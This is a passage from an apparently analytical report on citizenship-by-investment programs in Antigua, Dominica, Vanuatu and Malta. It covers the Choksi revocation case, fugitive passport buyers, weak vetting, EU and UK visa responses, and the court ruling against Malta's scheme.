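Antiguan law gave Browne few grounds for revoking Choksi's citizenship. *The Antigua and Barbuda Citizenship Act* (1982) lets the minister take citizenship from a naturalised person for a serious crime committed anywhere. But Choksi was a citizen by registration, and the Act allows registered citizens to lose their citizenship only if they obtained it by fraud, false representation or wilful concealment, or if they are convicted of treason or sedition in Antigua. Defrauding an Indian bank meets neither condition, so Browne had to argue that Choksi had lied or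 hidden something in his application. That argument is hard to reconcile with the unit's claim that it had looked into everything and found nothing wrong.

Browne sent Choksi a letter on 14 October 2019 alleging concealment and false representation. WIC News' *PM Browne must write to Dominica court, urges people from India* describes the letter as a revocation under section 10(2) of the Act. But section 10(2) requires the minister to give written notice *before* making an order. The citizen can then demand an enquiry, with a lawyer, before a committee chaired by a serving or former judge. If WIC News has the section right, the letter probably only started the revocation process. That would explain why Indian officials said in 2021 that Antigua had cancelled his citizenship while his lawyer told reporters it "has not been revoked", as Antigua News Room reported.

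Choksi challenged the decision in court. While the case was going on, he went missing from Antigua on 23 May 2021 and turned up in Dominica the next day, according to Antigua.news' *Choksi scores high-court victory in kidnapping case* (2023). Police there reportedly arrested him for illegal entry. He says Indian agents kidnapped him. In March 2023 an Antiguan judge refused the government's request to throw out his constitutional claim over the episode. A British court, however, found that he had offered no concrete evidence of a kidnapping by Indian agents and ordered him to put up £600,000 as security for legal costs, according to Antigua.news' *‘No evidence’: UK court dismisses Mehul Choksi’s abduction claim from Antigua* (2026).

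In April 2023 Antigua's High Court ruled that the government could not remove Choksi until his challenge to the revocation of his citizenship was resolved, as News Americas reported in *Mehul Choksi Cannot Be Removed From Antigua and Barbuda* (2023). Interpol's file commission had already deleted his red notice, a request to police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest someone, in November 2022. The deletion left him free to travel, according to Eastern Eye (2023).

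After Choksi travelled to Belgium, authorities there arrested him in April 2025 at India's request, and the country's top court rejected his final appeal in December. Raj (2026), in *India renews Choksi extradition push*, reported in September 2026 that he was still in a Belgian jail and that officials had not yet handed him over. His Antiguan citizenship had given him more than five years in a country that could not easily expel him, but it did not stop the Belgian courts from ruling for India.

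### Dominica's missing list

Choksi became famous because the sum was so large. Finding less famous buyers required a list of names, and Dominica made one hard to get. The government is supposed to publish new citizens' names in the official gazette, but it printed them irregularly and skipped whole years. It stopped altogether after a March 2019 issue with nearly 4,000 names caused a dispute about where the money had gone.

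The Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower group, collected dozens of old gazettes from libraries, private collections and the national archives. The gazettes listed about 7,700 buyers from 2007 to 2022, and the group shared the names with OCCRP and more than a dozen other media partners. OCCRP's *What is “Dominica: Passports of the Caribbean”?* explains how reporters identified the buyers. Since 2009 the gazette had given only names, often misspelled or transliterated from Arabic, Russian or Chinese. Reporters checked these against leaked financial files, relatives listed together, and company registers that record an owner's nationality. A dozen buyers confirmed their purchases when asked.

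Reporters found at least 30 buyers whom authorities later investigated, charged or convicted, and nearly a dozen who became fugitives. These are minimum figures because reporters could identify only a few of the hundreds of Chinese and Taiwanese names, and OCCRP found that more than 10,000 buyers seem never to have appeared in the gazette.

OCCRP's *Nearly a Dozen People Bought Dominica Passports Before Going on the Run* (2023) gives enough dates to compare several purchases with the first known accusation:

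| Buyer | Citizenship | First accusation OCCRP reports | Could checkers have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutasem Faouri, Jordan | 2010 | Anti-corruption inquiry, 2011 | No |
| Pai-Hung Wang and Ching-Yi Hsieh, Taiwan | 2017 | Criminal charges, 2019 | Not the charges, but there were warning signs |
| Glory Oseidebame and Muyiwa Charles Folorunso, Nigeria | 2017 | Police bulletins, 2021 | No |
| Prateek Vijay Gupta, India | 2018 | Federal police sought his arrest, 2022 | No |
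| Danhong Chen, United States | October 2018 | Regulator's complaint, October 2018 | Possibly, on the last day |

Mutasem Faouri was chief executive of a Jordanian financial firm that his father chaired. Both men bought citizenship in 2010. Jordan's Anti-Corruption Commission began investigating them in 2011, and police arrested them in 2012. Courts later convicted both, although an appeal was still pending in 2023. The father went to prison, but Mutasem vanished despite at least four travel bans and 17 arrest warrants. A Jordanian court said he had once bribed a police officer to warn him of arrest orders. In late 2022 he registered three companies in Britain, giving his nationality as Dominican and his residence as the United Arab Emirates.

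Nothing in OCCRP's account suggests that Dominica should have refused him in 2010; the failure came later. A Dominican passport lasts five years (CBC Barbados, 2024), so if his was still valid in 2022, officials must have renewed it after his arrest. A name search at renewal could easily have caught him.

Wang taught real estate investment to thousands of students in Taiwan. In 2016 he began telling them about a plan to grind gold into powder and sell it in India and Japan, and he and his staff promised returns of 20 to 36 percent a year. He and his wife, Hsieh, became citizens of Dominica in 2017 and left Taiwan in April 2019 after raising about US$32 million. A court later sentenced 13 employees, but the couple have not been tried. A police certificate would have been clean in 2017, but an investigator who asked how Wang made his money might have found the promised returns, which no honest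 business could reliably pay.

**Chen**, a Californian immigration lawyer, is the hardest case to judge. OCCRP's summary says she became a citizen in the month she was indicted, but the dates in the article point to October 2018, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed a civil complaint against her. She was criminally charged with immigration fraud in 2019, after she had left the country. The SEC accused her and her husband of refusing to produce documents, so she must have known about the inquiry before the complaint, though a private investigator probably could not have. Once the complaint was public, a two-minute search would have found it, but only if someone searched again just before issuing the certificate.

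### The government's answer

Prime Minister Roosevelt Skerrit responded to the stories before they came out. OCCRP's *Investigation Reveals Thousands Who Bought ‘Golden Passports’ From Dominica* (2023) reported that he told a press conference that if someone becomes a citizen today and breaks the law tomorrow, "you can't blame the program for that". Breaking Belize News' *From Afghan Spymasters to Gaddafi’s Colonel* (2023) reported that he compared the program with American green cards and alleged that opposition politicians had paid the reporters. He also said that the program paid for thousands of homes and for the national employment scheme.

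His defence holds for most of the fugitives, and OCCRP itself wrote that Dominica could not be accused of knowingly selling passports to criminals in those cases. It does not hold for two other buyers. Asadullah Khalid, a former Afghan intelligence chief, became a citizen in 2017. A Canadian diplomat had testified in 2009 that Khalid was known to torture people personally, and journalists and human rights groups had repeated and added to the allegations. Khalid called them propaganda. Dominica could have refused him without a conviction, because its rules excluded anyone involved in activity likely to bring the country into disrepute.

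Rakesh Wadhwa, who ran casinos in Nepal, left the country in 2010 to avoid arrest over unpaid taxes. He told reporters that when he applied for citizenship in 2016, his agent promised that the American firm doing the due diligence would not look at ongoing cases. "They did not ask me any questions," he said. The agent did not respond to OCCRP. This is only Wadhwa's account, but it also reflects badly on him, and the head of the program acknowledged that year that it rejected just 2 percent of applicants.

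Ali Reza Monfared, an Iranian oil trader and Dominican citizen since 2009, set up a company in Malaysia to market the citizenship program. Its website promised that "no information" would go to an applicant's home country. That promise would appeal to dissidents and embezzlers alike, and keeping it would rule out asking the home country's police whether they were investigating an applicant. Dominica gave Monfared a diplomatic passport in 2015 and revoked it in 2016. Iran later imprisoned him for helping to embezzle oil money, which his son says he did not do.

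### Why revocation is slow

Skerrit's government did not tell OCCRP whether it had revoked the citizenship of anyone on the list. Caribbean governments can revoke a bought citizenship, but it carries the same constitutional rights as one acquired by birth, including the right to a hearing.

In March 2018, Grenada registered Muhammed Ehsan, a Pakistani married to a Grenadian, as a citizen, even though an earlier due diligence report had described him as a terrorist. Within two weeks, the minister revoked his citizenship based on confidential information, without telling him why or hearing his side. In *The Attorney General of Grenada v Muhammed Ehsan* (2020), the regional appeal court held that this was unconstitutional, struck out the words in the law that had allowed it, and awarded Ehsan $50,000. The judges accepted that national security can justify limits on a citizen's rights, but not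 a complete denial of due process. Ehsan gained his citizenship through marriage, but the court's reasoning also applies to people who buy theirs.

Dia Forrester, who had appeared for Grenada in that case and later became its attorney general, applied the lesson to citizenship sales in *A perspective on revoking citizenship obtained by investment through underselling* (2024). Forrester writes that each person facing revocation must get notice, a chance to respond and full reasons, and that fraud has a high threshold of proof. A buyer who followed a lawyer's advice may not have intended any fraud. If the checkers knew the damaging fact and approved the application anyway, the government will struggle to show that the applicant concealed it.

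Dominica has nonetheless revoked citizenships in bulk. The *Citizenship (Deprivation) Order, 2024* took citizenship from 68 people in June 2024 for "fraud, false representation or the concealment of a material fact", without specifying which ground applied to each person. NY Carib News reported that they had become citizens between November 2019 and May 2022, so they had held citizenship for between two and nearly five years. A second order followed in August.

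Later that June the government also widened its powers. Under the *Commonwealth of Dominica Citizenship by Investment Regulations, 2024*, anyone who is sentenced to 12 months or more in prison in any country after becoming a citizen "shall be deprived" of citizenship. This only partly closes the gap that Antigua faced with Choksi, because someone who flees before trial may never be sentenced. The rule also makes no exception for political convictions, and some of Dominica's buyers come from countries where courts jail the government's opponents. After the Ehsan ruling, a court would probably insist on a hearing even where the regulations leave the minister no choice.

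### Britain requires visas

On 19 July 2023, almost three months before OCCRP published, Home Secretary Suella Braverman told Parliament that all Dominicans would need a visa to visit Britain from 3 pm that day. She said there had been "clear and evident abuse" of Dominica's program, including grants of citizenship to "individuals known to pose a risk to the UK", according to the text of her statement on the immigration law site EIN. People who had already booked could still travel without a visa until 16 August, according to a notice from the St Kitts and Nevis Consulate General in Toronto.

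Braverman named nobody, so outsiders cannot tell how many such people there were or whether Dominica had been warned about them. Her phrase "known to pose a risk" describes people like Khalid better than people like Faouri. The Home Office gave OCCRP slightly more detail, listing poor due diligence, new citizens' freedom to change their names, and the lack of any residence requirement.

Skerrit called the decision "unfortunate". Dominica made interviews compulsory the same month, and in August Skerrit announced that it would stop selling citizenship to some groups of applicants from Iraq, Belarus and Russia, according to Dominica News Online's *PM outlines new measures in CBI program moving forward* (2023). The 2024 regulations went further by putting the financial intelligence unit in charge of vetting and banning name changes for five years, except on marriage. They did not add a residence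 requirement, and the application still includes a form for waiving one. Britain has kept the visa rule, and the United States imposed partial travel restrictions in December 2025.

The visa rule applies to the island's 70,000 or so residents as well as to the buyers. It lets British officials check Dominicans before they travel. It would not have stopped Faouri from registering his three companies, since he did not need to enter Britain to do so.

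## Vanuatu: fast sales and the loss of visa-free travel

Vanuatu, a Pacific archipelago of about 300,000 people, sells citizenship faster and more cheaply than the Caribbean states do, and buyers never have to visit. Its citizens lost visa-free travel to Britain in July 2023, at the same time as Dominica's, and have since lost it to the European Union.

Vanuatu charges a single applicant US$130,000 and a couple with two children US$180,000, plus US$5,000 for due diligence, according to its Citizenship Office's *Fees and Charges*. The standard donation in St Kitts is US$250,000. Vanuatu's process typically took just over a month, according to *Citizenship for sale*, Euan Ward's 2021 investigation for the Guardian.

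Applicants deal only with an agent. According to the European Commission's *Suspension of the visa exemption for nationals of Vanuatu* (2024), the government's Citizenship Office neither met applicants nor contacted their home countries. The agents did both the marketing and the first round of checks. Most of their websites promised visa-free entry to the EU and mentioned that buyers could change their names.

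Citizenship sales made up a third of Vanuatu's government revenue in 2020 and 2021, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by the European Commission. IMI put the share for 2020 at 42 percent. Opposition leader Ralph Regenvanu told the Guardian that the program's benefit to "a country with very limited resources" was money.

### Selling passports before it was legal

The present schemes date from May 2015, but people were selling Vanuatu passports long before that. Under the constitution in 1997, foreigners could apply for citizenship only after ten years of continuous residence. The Vanuatu Ombudsman's *Appointment of Resort Las Vegas Group as Agent for Immigration Scheme* (1997) describes how a South Korean named Jae Yong Jung obtained citizenship in eight months.

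Jung left most of the application form blank. He wrote that he had arrived in September 1996 and would invest US$100 million, but he attached no proof of the money. Two officials signed his certificate as chairman and member of the Citizenship Commission, the body that grants citizenship, though neither had ever belonged to it. He had a passport six days later.

In June 1997 the foreign minister appointed Jung's company as the government's exclusive agent for an "immigration scheme". The company then signed a contract with a Sydney firm to sell 60,000 to 80,000 citizenships for US$17,000 to US$25,000 each. The government was to receive 700,000 vatu, about US$5,900, per family. The Ombudsman calculated that the sales could have doubled Vanuatu's population.

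Jung was also a fugitive. He had served three years in a South Korean prison for robbery of military goods and fled the country in 1992 while police wanted him for counterfeiting securities. Nobody in Vanuatu's government had asked South Korea for a police clearance. After the Ombudsman uncovered his past and local police arrested him, 17 members of parliament and three ministers, including the prime minister, wrote to the South Korean embassy asking for a pardon.

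In 2005 the Vanuatu Ombudsman looked at another group of buyers, Chinese businessmen, and found no receipts showing they had paid the official fees. Citizenship sales are now legal, but missing checks with home countries and doubtful receipts both recur later.

### The Guardian's list

Until 2021, outsiders knew little about who was buying Vanuatu passports. Ward used Vanuatu's freedom of information scheme to get internal documents listing the name and nationality of everyone who received a passport in 2020 and January 2021 through the Development Support Program or the Vanuatu Contribution Program. Vanuatu issued about 2,200 of these passports in 2020, roughly 1,200 of them to Chinese nationals. The Guardian spent several months comparing the names with court records, electoral rolls, death records and social media, and confirmed the identities of dozens of people.

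The accusations against them vary widely in weight. The table combines Ward's account with the dates in IMI Daily's *From List of 2,000+ Names, Journalists Uncover Handful of Questionable Vanuatu Cases*.

| Buyer | Citizenship | Legal position in 2021 | Public before the grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayyam Garipoglu, Turkish banker | January 2020 | Convicted of embezzlement and of harbouring a fugitive | Yes, since 2011 and 2013 |
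| Ghali Belkecir, former head of Algeria's gendarmerie | 2020 or January 2021 | Wanted on four arrest warrants | Unclear |
| Zhou Xiang Huang, fund manager in Australia | May 2020 | Wanted after reportedly fleeing in July 2020 | No |
| Gianluigi Torzi, Italian businessman | 2020 or January 2021 | Accused of extorting €15 million from Vatican officials, which he denied | Unclear |
| Raees and Ameer Cajee, South African cryptocurrency entrepreneurs | October 2020 and January 2021 | Accused by investors' lawyers of taking US$3.6 billion in bitcoin, which they denied | No |
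| Vinay Mishra, former Indian politician | November 2020 | Accused of corruption, which he planned to contest | No |
| Abdul Rahman Khiti, Syrian businessman | January 2021 | Not accused himself; the US had sanctioned several of his companies | Yes, by a few weeks |

Other names were merely surprising. Fayez al-Sarraj was prime minister of Libya when he and his family became citizens of Vanuatu in January 2020, and the Guardian did not suggest he had done anything wrong. Two buyers who applied on Chinese passports had the same names as a senior North Korean politician and his wife, but the Guardian could not confirm who they were.

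IMI Daily replied that the Guardian had reviewed some 2,000 names and found a handful of doubtful ones. It said most of the accusations had surfaced only after citizenship was granted, and it accepted only Garipoglu's case as a glaringly negligent approval. The magazine is right about the timing for the Cajees, Mishra and Huang, whose cases resemble those of the Dominican fugitives who had clean records when they applied.

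The Guardian had identified only dozens of the 2,000 buyers, though, presumably starting with the names that looked most interesting, and nobody outside government knows much about the rest. The list therefore can't show whether the rate of bad buyers was high or low.

A second reply, IMI Daily's *More Feelings Than Facts*, argued that vetting had found no criminal record for any of the people named. That is a strange defence of Garipoglu's approval, since the complaint is that the vetting missed his convictions. Officials said their databases had shown nothing and Interpol had no notice for him. But someone who has been to prison may not have a notice if police are no longer looking for him. A search of the Turkish press would have been a better check.

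Ronald Warsal, then chairman of the Citizenship Commission, said that Khiti had applied before the United States sanctioned him and that the screeners found nothing against him. But the commission approved him a few weeks after the sanctions were published, so another search on the day of the decision would have raised the issue. Vanuatu revoked Khiti's citizenship in August 2021. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, called this the first revocation under the scheme, although IMI Daily reported that four Chinese nationals had lost their citizenship in 2019.

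Khiti also got past Vanuatu's ban on citizens of Syria, Iraq, Iran, Yemen and North Korea. The ban exempted people who had lived elsewhere for five years, and he had supplied proof that he had. A former Syrian governor on the list qualified with six years of Lebanese residence permits, although a permit proves only that someone is allowed to live in a country. Ward identified several buyers who were living in the banned countries when they applied.

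Regenvanu thought the state's financial intelligence unit, which checked applicants, "obviously doesn't have the capacity". He wanted an international due diligence firm to help, and Warsal said the government was in the final stages of hiring one. Three years later the European Commission reported that Vanuatu still did not seem to use one.

### Europe's case

Vanuatu's citizens gained visa-free travel to the EU on 28 May 2015, three days after the country began selling citizenship under its present schemes. The European Commission started asking questions in 2017. In July 2019 it learned that Vanuatu had given citizenship to people listed in Interpol's databases, and that officials had failed to spot forged documents, including clean criminal records. The Commission has not published how many such people there were.

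Between 2017 and 2021 the Commission repeatedly warned Vanuatu that it might bring back visas. It objected that applicants needed no interview or contact with the authorities, that processing was too quick for serious screening, that refusals were very rare, and that name changes were easy. Some of its complaints had little to do with vetting. More than 10,000 passports had gone to people who would otherwise have needed a visa, and agents were advertising the scheme as a way round the visa procedure. Even perfect background checks would not have solved this problem, because buyers would still have avoided the EU's own assessment of each traveller.

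The EU's visa suspension mechanism, its procedure for ending visa-free travel for a country's nationals, works in stages. Vanuatu was the first country to go through it on security grounds:

- **May 2022:** a partial suspension took effect for nine months, while the two sides were supposed to discuss remedies. They agreed on a task force and a progress report, but the Commission heard of no reforms during this period.
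- **February 2023:** the EU extended the suspension to all Vanuatu citizens for 18 months. Four more meetings followed.
- **May 2024:** the Commission proposed moving Vanuatu permanently to the list of countries whose citizens need visas, and it prolonged the suspension until February 2025 so that lawmakers had time to decide.
- **December 2024:** the EU removed Vanuatu from the visa-free list.

#### The reform of 2023

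Vanuatu changed its law in March 2023, replacing a screening committee appointed by the prime minister with checks by the police, the financial intelligence unit and the immigration service. An Interpol listing now meant automatic refusal, and the screeners had 14 days to finish, or 30 if they needed more time.

The Commission accepted that this made it harder for people on Interpol's lists to get through. Its main remaining objection was that Vanuatu did not exchange information with applicants' home countries. An official in Port Vila, the capital, cannot reliably tell whether a police certificate from Lagos or Chengdu is genuine without asking the office that supposedly issued it. Vanuatu also had no private investigators who could check applicants in their home countries.

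Asking the home country about an applicant can alert a repressive government that one of its citizens is looking for a way to leave. The inquiry may also go to the wrong country. Norman Joseph, who works for an agency in Vanuatu, told New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, that some Chinese buyers also have a Mexican passport and apply with that (*Vanuatu citizenship sales strong despite currency hassles and integrity issues*, 2026). An inquiry to Mexico might reveal nothing about what the applicant had done in China.

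Passports already issued also remained a problem. Vanuatu told the Commission that since 2021 its law had barred dual citizens from registering a new name, but that it had no records of the name changes registered until 2019. It could not say how many buyers had taken new names, so it could not check on them. One agent's brochure had told customers they could get a passport in a new name just by writing a letter explaining their reasons.

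IMI Daily's *Vanuatu Defends Granting Citizenship to Convicted Businessman Amid Passport Misuse Allegations* describes a Chinese national whom Philippine officers detained at Manila airport with a Vanuatu passport in the name of Alex Cooper. He spoke little English and had never been to Vanuatu. The passport dated from February 2021, and he had first entered the Philippines on it in June 2022. The case suggests that a routine border check may require little of a passport holder, though it doesn't prove that he had changed his name in Vanuatu or that the passport was improper.

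#### Numbers that do not agree

The Commission asked for statistics several times and got different answers:

| Vanuatu's reply | Period covered | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2015 to August 2020 | About 4,000 successful applications, 1 refused, 15 citizenships later revoked |
| January 2022 | 2015 to 2021 | 14,504 applications, 13,489 citizenships granted, 1,015 refused or revoked |
| July 2023 | 2022 | 682 applications |
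| October 2023 | 2022 | 127 successful applicants |
| March 2024 | 2022 | 875 applications, 5 refused |

The January 2022 figure of 1,015 refusals and revocations looks doubtful because it exactly equals the number of applications minus the number of grants. If it was calculated that way, it counts anyone who had withdrawn or was still waiting for an answer as refused. The accompanying rate of about 9.6 percent is 1,015 divided by the number of passports issued. A rejection rate should be calculated from the number of applications, which gives 7 percent.

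The March 2024 reply showed far fewer refusals: 4 out of 1,072 applications in 2021, 5 out of 875 in 2022 and 22 out of 1,113 in 2023. The total for 2022 and 2023 was 27 refusals out of 1,988 applications, or 1.4 percent. Brussels Signal's *Vanuatu has approved hundreds of passports for Russian nationals* (2024) quoted these two-year figures when the EU removed the waiver.

A leaked list supports this last set of figures. Izambard and Raymond (2025), writing for the newsletter Intelligence Online, obtained the official list of people who acquired Vanuatu passports in 2022 and 2023. It has 1,961 names, which equals the 1,988 applications minus the 27 refusals. The split between the two years differs, perhaps because some people applied in one year and received their passports in the next. But because the totals match, it is hard to believe the October 2023 reply, which gave 127 successful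 applicants for 2022 and 130 for 2023, unless those figures measured something else.

Some evidence suggests that Vanuatu's low refusal rate is not explained by agents turning away bad applicants beforehand. According to DFAT, a Vanuatu newspaper reported in September 2021 that due diligence checks had found adverse records for between 2 and 5 percent of applicants. That would be roughly 20 to 50 of that year's 1,072 applicants, yet Vanuatu later reported only four refusals. If the newspaper was right, the authorities approved most of the people their own checkers had flagged.

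Vanuatu refused only a few applications. In an explanatory note quoted by RNZ (2024), the European Parliament's rapporteur, Cunha, expressed concern that it had approved every one. This was an overstatement, but the refusals were too few to weaken the criticism much.

Izambard and Raymond also named some of the newer buyers. Rustam Inoyatov, who ran Uzbekistan's secret service from 1995 to 2018, became a citizen in 2023 with several relatives. Other buyers included Vadym Mashurov, a Ukrainian who made a fortune in cryptocurrencies and is wanted in Kazakhstan, and Russian oligarchs under sanctions. About 250 Russians received passports in 2023, more than a quarter of that year's total. The Caribbean programs stopped accepting Russians that year, but Vanuatu's list of restricted countries did not include Russia.

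### Modi, Tate and the conviction rule

Some officials in Vanuatu had treated an applicant's own word as evidence. According to a report that Coda Story quoted, Robin Kapapa, who ran the program, said that Atul and Rajesh Gupta, brothers accused of large-scale corruption in South Africa, became citizens in 2019 "upon declaring their innocence". The brothers still deny the accusations. Two cases that came to light in 2025 show how much the authorities still relied on the absence of a conviction.

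Lalit Modi founded the Indian Premier League, a cricket competition, and moved to Britain in 2010 amid accusations that he had rigged bids and taken kickbacks. He denies wrongdoing. In March 2025, after becoming a citizen of Vanuatu, he applied to give up his Indian citizenship. Vanuatu's prime minister, Jotham Napat, ordered the Citizenship Commission to begin cancelling his Vanuatu passport.

Napat said that the standard checks had found no convictions, according to the Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister orders cancellation of passport* (2025). He had just learned that Interpol had twice refused India's requests for an alert because there was too little judicial evidence. An alert would have led to automatic refusal. But Vanuatu's financial intelligence unit had already told the citizenship office about the allegations in 2024, and the commission approved Modi anyway, according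 to *Vanuatu is scrambling to cancel the citizenship of fugitive Indian ex-IPL boss* (Jose and Lowonbu, 2025). More checking would not have kept Modi out, because the commission already had the warning when it approved him.

The new chairman of the commission, Charles Maniel, then said that the law did not let him revoke Modi's citizenship without a conviction. Nobody had charged Modi at that point. Napat argued instead that citizenship was a privilege and that avoiding extradition was not a legitimate reason to seek it. Maniel said the news had attracted about 15 million views for Vanuatu, "so it's a plus for us".

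Three months later OCCRP reported that Andrew Tate, an influencer with American and British citizenship, had also bought a Vanuatu passport. The commission approved him on 15 December 2022, the month Romanian authorities arrested him. By the time of the report, prosecutors in Romania and Britain had charged him with crimes including rape and human trafficking. *Vanuatu to review citizenship after Andrew Tate reportedly bought 'golden passport'* (Welwel, Walden and Dingwall, 2025) notes that he denies all the charges.

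The Citizenship Office defended the approval, saying that the financial intelligence unit, Interpol and the British police had all cleared him. According to RNZ's *Vanuatu Citizenship Office hits back at Tate report* (2025), it also denied that he had been under investigation in Britain when he applied. OCCRP replied that its report concerned a Romanian investigation, not a British one, and that newspapers around the world had covered it. A British police certificate would not have shown the Romanian investigation. OCCRP added that Vanuatu issued the passport while he was in a Romanian jail.

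A government spokesman called the case a "lapse" and said Vanuatu would revoke Tate's citizenship. Maniel again said he needed a conviction first. Requiring a conviction protects people from losing their citizenship over a false accusation, but it most helps buyers who can stay out of reach of the court that would try them.

The government can also cancel a passport without revoking citizenship. In March 2025 the immigration department cancelled the passports of three Chinese nationals, Huang Bo, Liu Hong and Tang Ying, for obtaining them through false representations. According to Fiji Global News, Huang received his passport in April 2022, when he was already facing criminal charges. Investigators found that he had given misleading information. Liu and Tang received theirs in June 2022, three months before Interpol became interested in them over pyramid selling. Vanuatu took another two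 and a half years to act, although any search of Interpol's lists after September 2022 should have turned up both names.

### New rules and record sales

After the Modi affair, Napat's government suspended one of the program's routes, the Capital Investment Immigration Plan, in March 2025 and later raised the plan's price for a single applicant from US$100,000 to US$115,000, according to IMI Daily's *Vanuatu Set to Raise CIIP Investment Amounts*. It also began sending invoices for application fees through the treasury to close what the citizenship office's *Enhanced financial integration for all citizenship applications* (2025) called "the likely source of corruption". Later that year the authorities investigated four agents for forging payment receipts, according to IMI Daily's *Vanuatu Bans Russians and Sudanese From CBI Program*.

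The Parliament of Vanuatu's *Bill for the Citizenship (Amendment) Act* (2025) deals with the weakness that let Modi in. If the financial intelligence unit reports adverse information about an applicant, the commission "must set aside" the application, and the person can reapply only after the unit has cleared them. The bill does not define adverse information, so the unit could stop someone over a minor newspaper story or overlook a serious one. It also declares the commission independent but requires it to follow the government's general policy directions. PINA, a Pacific news agency, reported that Allan Liki, a former head of the citizenship office, said during the parliamentary debate that politicians had interfered in the program too much.

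Applicants have also had to supply biometric data since July 2025, and a collection office opened in Hong Kong that September, according to Passportivity's *Vanuatu citizenship by investment* (2025), a guide by a firm that sells passports. Many buyers now have to appear in person, but they still don't have to travel to Vanuatu.

The government has been slower to account for past sales. A commission of inquiry into the program submitted its report in May 2025, but the government still had not published it in January 2026. In February, the Council of Ministers told agencies to act on the recommendations in the first part of the report, according to the Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office's *COI Report And Recommendations* (2026), which does not specify what they were.

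In March 2026 a compliance manager told agents in a memo that Russians and Sudanese could no longer apply. Two days later Maniel withdrew the memo as a "clerical error" and said both nationalities were welcome, according to IMI Daily's *Vanuatu Reverses Russia Ban, Calls Original Memo a “Clerical Error”*. Vanuatu amended the program's regulations later that month. The changes responded to losses from currency conversion and did not raise fees, according to an agent's summary, *Vanuatu Amends Citizenship Program* (2026).

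Losing visa-free access to Europe hurt sales at first. Revenue from the schemes fell by 27 percent after the suspension began in 2022, and IMI Daily estimates that it dropped from US$132.6 million in 2020 to about US$60 million in 2024. Revenue then recovered. PINA reported about 14 billion vatu (US$115 million) for the first eight months of 2025, twice the target for the whole year. In the first half of 2026, the treasury received US$95.5 million, around 39 percent of government revenue excluding donor funds, according to *Vanuatu CBI Revenue Higher Than Ever Despite Loss of Visa-Free Europe* (Abbas, 2026). At that pace, revenue in 2026 would easily exceed the record set in 2020.

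RNZ quoted a much lower figure, US$31 million for 2025, and some 2,000 new citizens. The two numbers are hard to reconcile because the average would be about US$15,500 per person, and even a family of four pays US$45,000 per person.

Agents told RNZ that buyers wanted a "Plan B" in an unstable world, lower taxes, or visa-free travel to the countries that still allowed it. Vanuatu had also become cheaper by comparison once the Caribbean programs agreed on a minimum price of US$200,000, and it still accepted Russians. No published survey of buyers separates these reasons. But sales reached a record after Vanuatu had lost visa-free access to both Britain and the EU, so it is hard to argue that travel to Europe was buyers' main reason.

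Banking restrictions have caused citizenship agents more trouble than the visa decision did. Vanuatu is on the EU's list of countries with weak controls against money laundering. In September 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which handled foreign payments for the National Bank of Vanuatu, said it would stop processing transfers for the agents. It blocked transfers in US dollars first and then in Australian dollars, and by January 2026, according to one agent, buyers could pay only in Japanese yen.

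## Malta: EU citizenship sold until the 2025 judgment

Malta sold citizenship from 2014 until 2025, when the EU's highest court ruled that the sale broke EU law. Cyprus had already closed its program when Bulgaria ended its own in 2022, which left Malta as the only EU country selling citizenship. The EU responded to Vanuatu's passport sales by requiring visas for Vanuatu's citizens, but it could not do the same to Malta, because Malta is a member state and anyone who becomes Maltese also becomes an EU citizen.

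A Maltese passport lets the buyer live, work or start a business in any of the 27 EU countries, whereas St Kitts and Vanuatu passports at most allow short visits to Europe without a visa. Long stays have conditions, such as having enough money, but someone who has paid €600,000 for a passport will usually meet them. Buyers can also vote in local and European Parliament elections wherever in the EU they live, and any member state's embassy must help them in countries where Malta has none. The other 26 governments have no say in who gets these rights, because EU law obliges them to recognise a nationality that any member grants.

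Transparency International's *Golden passports on trial* argues that EU citizens also face less scrutiny when they open a bank account or a company. In 2023 the group searched French company records and found at least 20 buyers of Maltese citizenship who had opened companies in France and declared only their Maltese nationality. Most were originally from Russia. Omitting their original nationality may well have been lawful, but it gave French registrars and banks no reason to look for Russian records.

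### The two schemes

Prime Minister Joseph Muscat introduced the first scheme in September 2013 while parliament was in recess, according to the Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation's *Reporting from the Passport Papers* (2021). Under the original law, buyers had to pay but needed no tie to Malta. In January 2014, facing accusations that it was selling EU passports, the government added a 12-month residence requirement that it had agreed with the European Commission.

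A second scheme, officially called citizenship "for exceptional services by direct investment", replaced the first in November 2020. The main terms of both appear in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2025) and the Office of the Regulator's *Eleventh Annual Report on the Granting of Citizenship for Exceptional Services* (2025).

| | 2014 scheme | 2020 scheme |
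|---|---|---|
| Payment to the state | €650,000 | €600,000 after 36 months' residence, or €750,000 after 12 months |
| Extra for a spouse or minor child | €25,000 each | €50,000 each |
| Home, kept for five years | Bought for at least €350,000 or rented for €16,000 a year | Bought for at least €700,000 or rented for €16,000 a year |
| Other payments | €150,000 in Maltese shares, bonds or similar | €10,000 donation to a charity, club or similar body |
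| Limit on main applicants | 1,800 | 400 a year and 1,500 in total |

The cheapest route under the 2020 scheme cost a single buyer €690,000 before fees: €600,000 for the state, €80,000 in rent and €10,000 for charity. An extra €150,000 cut the wait by two years. Of the 173 main applicants who became citizens under this scheme in 2024, 169 rented rather than bought a home.

By the end of 2024, Malta had granted citizenship to 1,830 investors and 4,322 family members under the two schemes. The government said it had earned more than €1.4 billion from them since 2015, according to the BBC's *Malta's golden passport scheme breaks EU law, top court rules*. Henley & Partners, which had relaunched the St Kitts program, helped design the 2014 scheme and promoted it. The firm had received about €56 million from buyers' contributions by the end of 2024.

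### The Passport Papers

In April 2021, a group of news organisations published the Passport Papers, leaked emails and documents about the 2014 scheme. Most of the material came from a whistleblower who had first approached Daphne Caruana Galizia, the journalist who questioned the licensing of Pilatus Bank. After her murder in 2017, the source turned to the foundation named after her, which shared the files with the Guardian, the Dossier Center and five Maltese outlets. *Reporting from the Passport Papers collaboration* (Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation, 2021) describes one story showing that Henley had sought agreements with local firms, including Pilatus, to introduce clients.

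The Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation counted the days applicants had spent in Malta while applying and found an average of 16 and a median of 14 (*Newspaper subscriptions and six-hour visits to Malta*, 2021). Agents had told clients privately that a few days would be enough. Jonathan Cardona, who ran the government agency in charge of the scheme, said that "a number of days" satisfied the rule.

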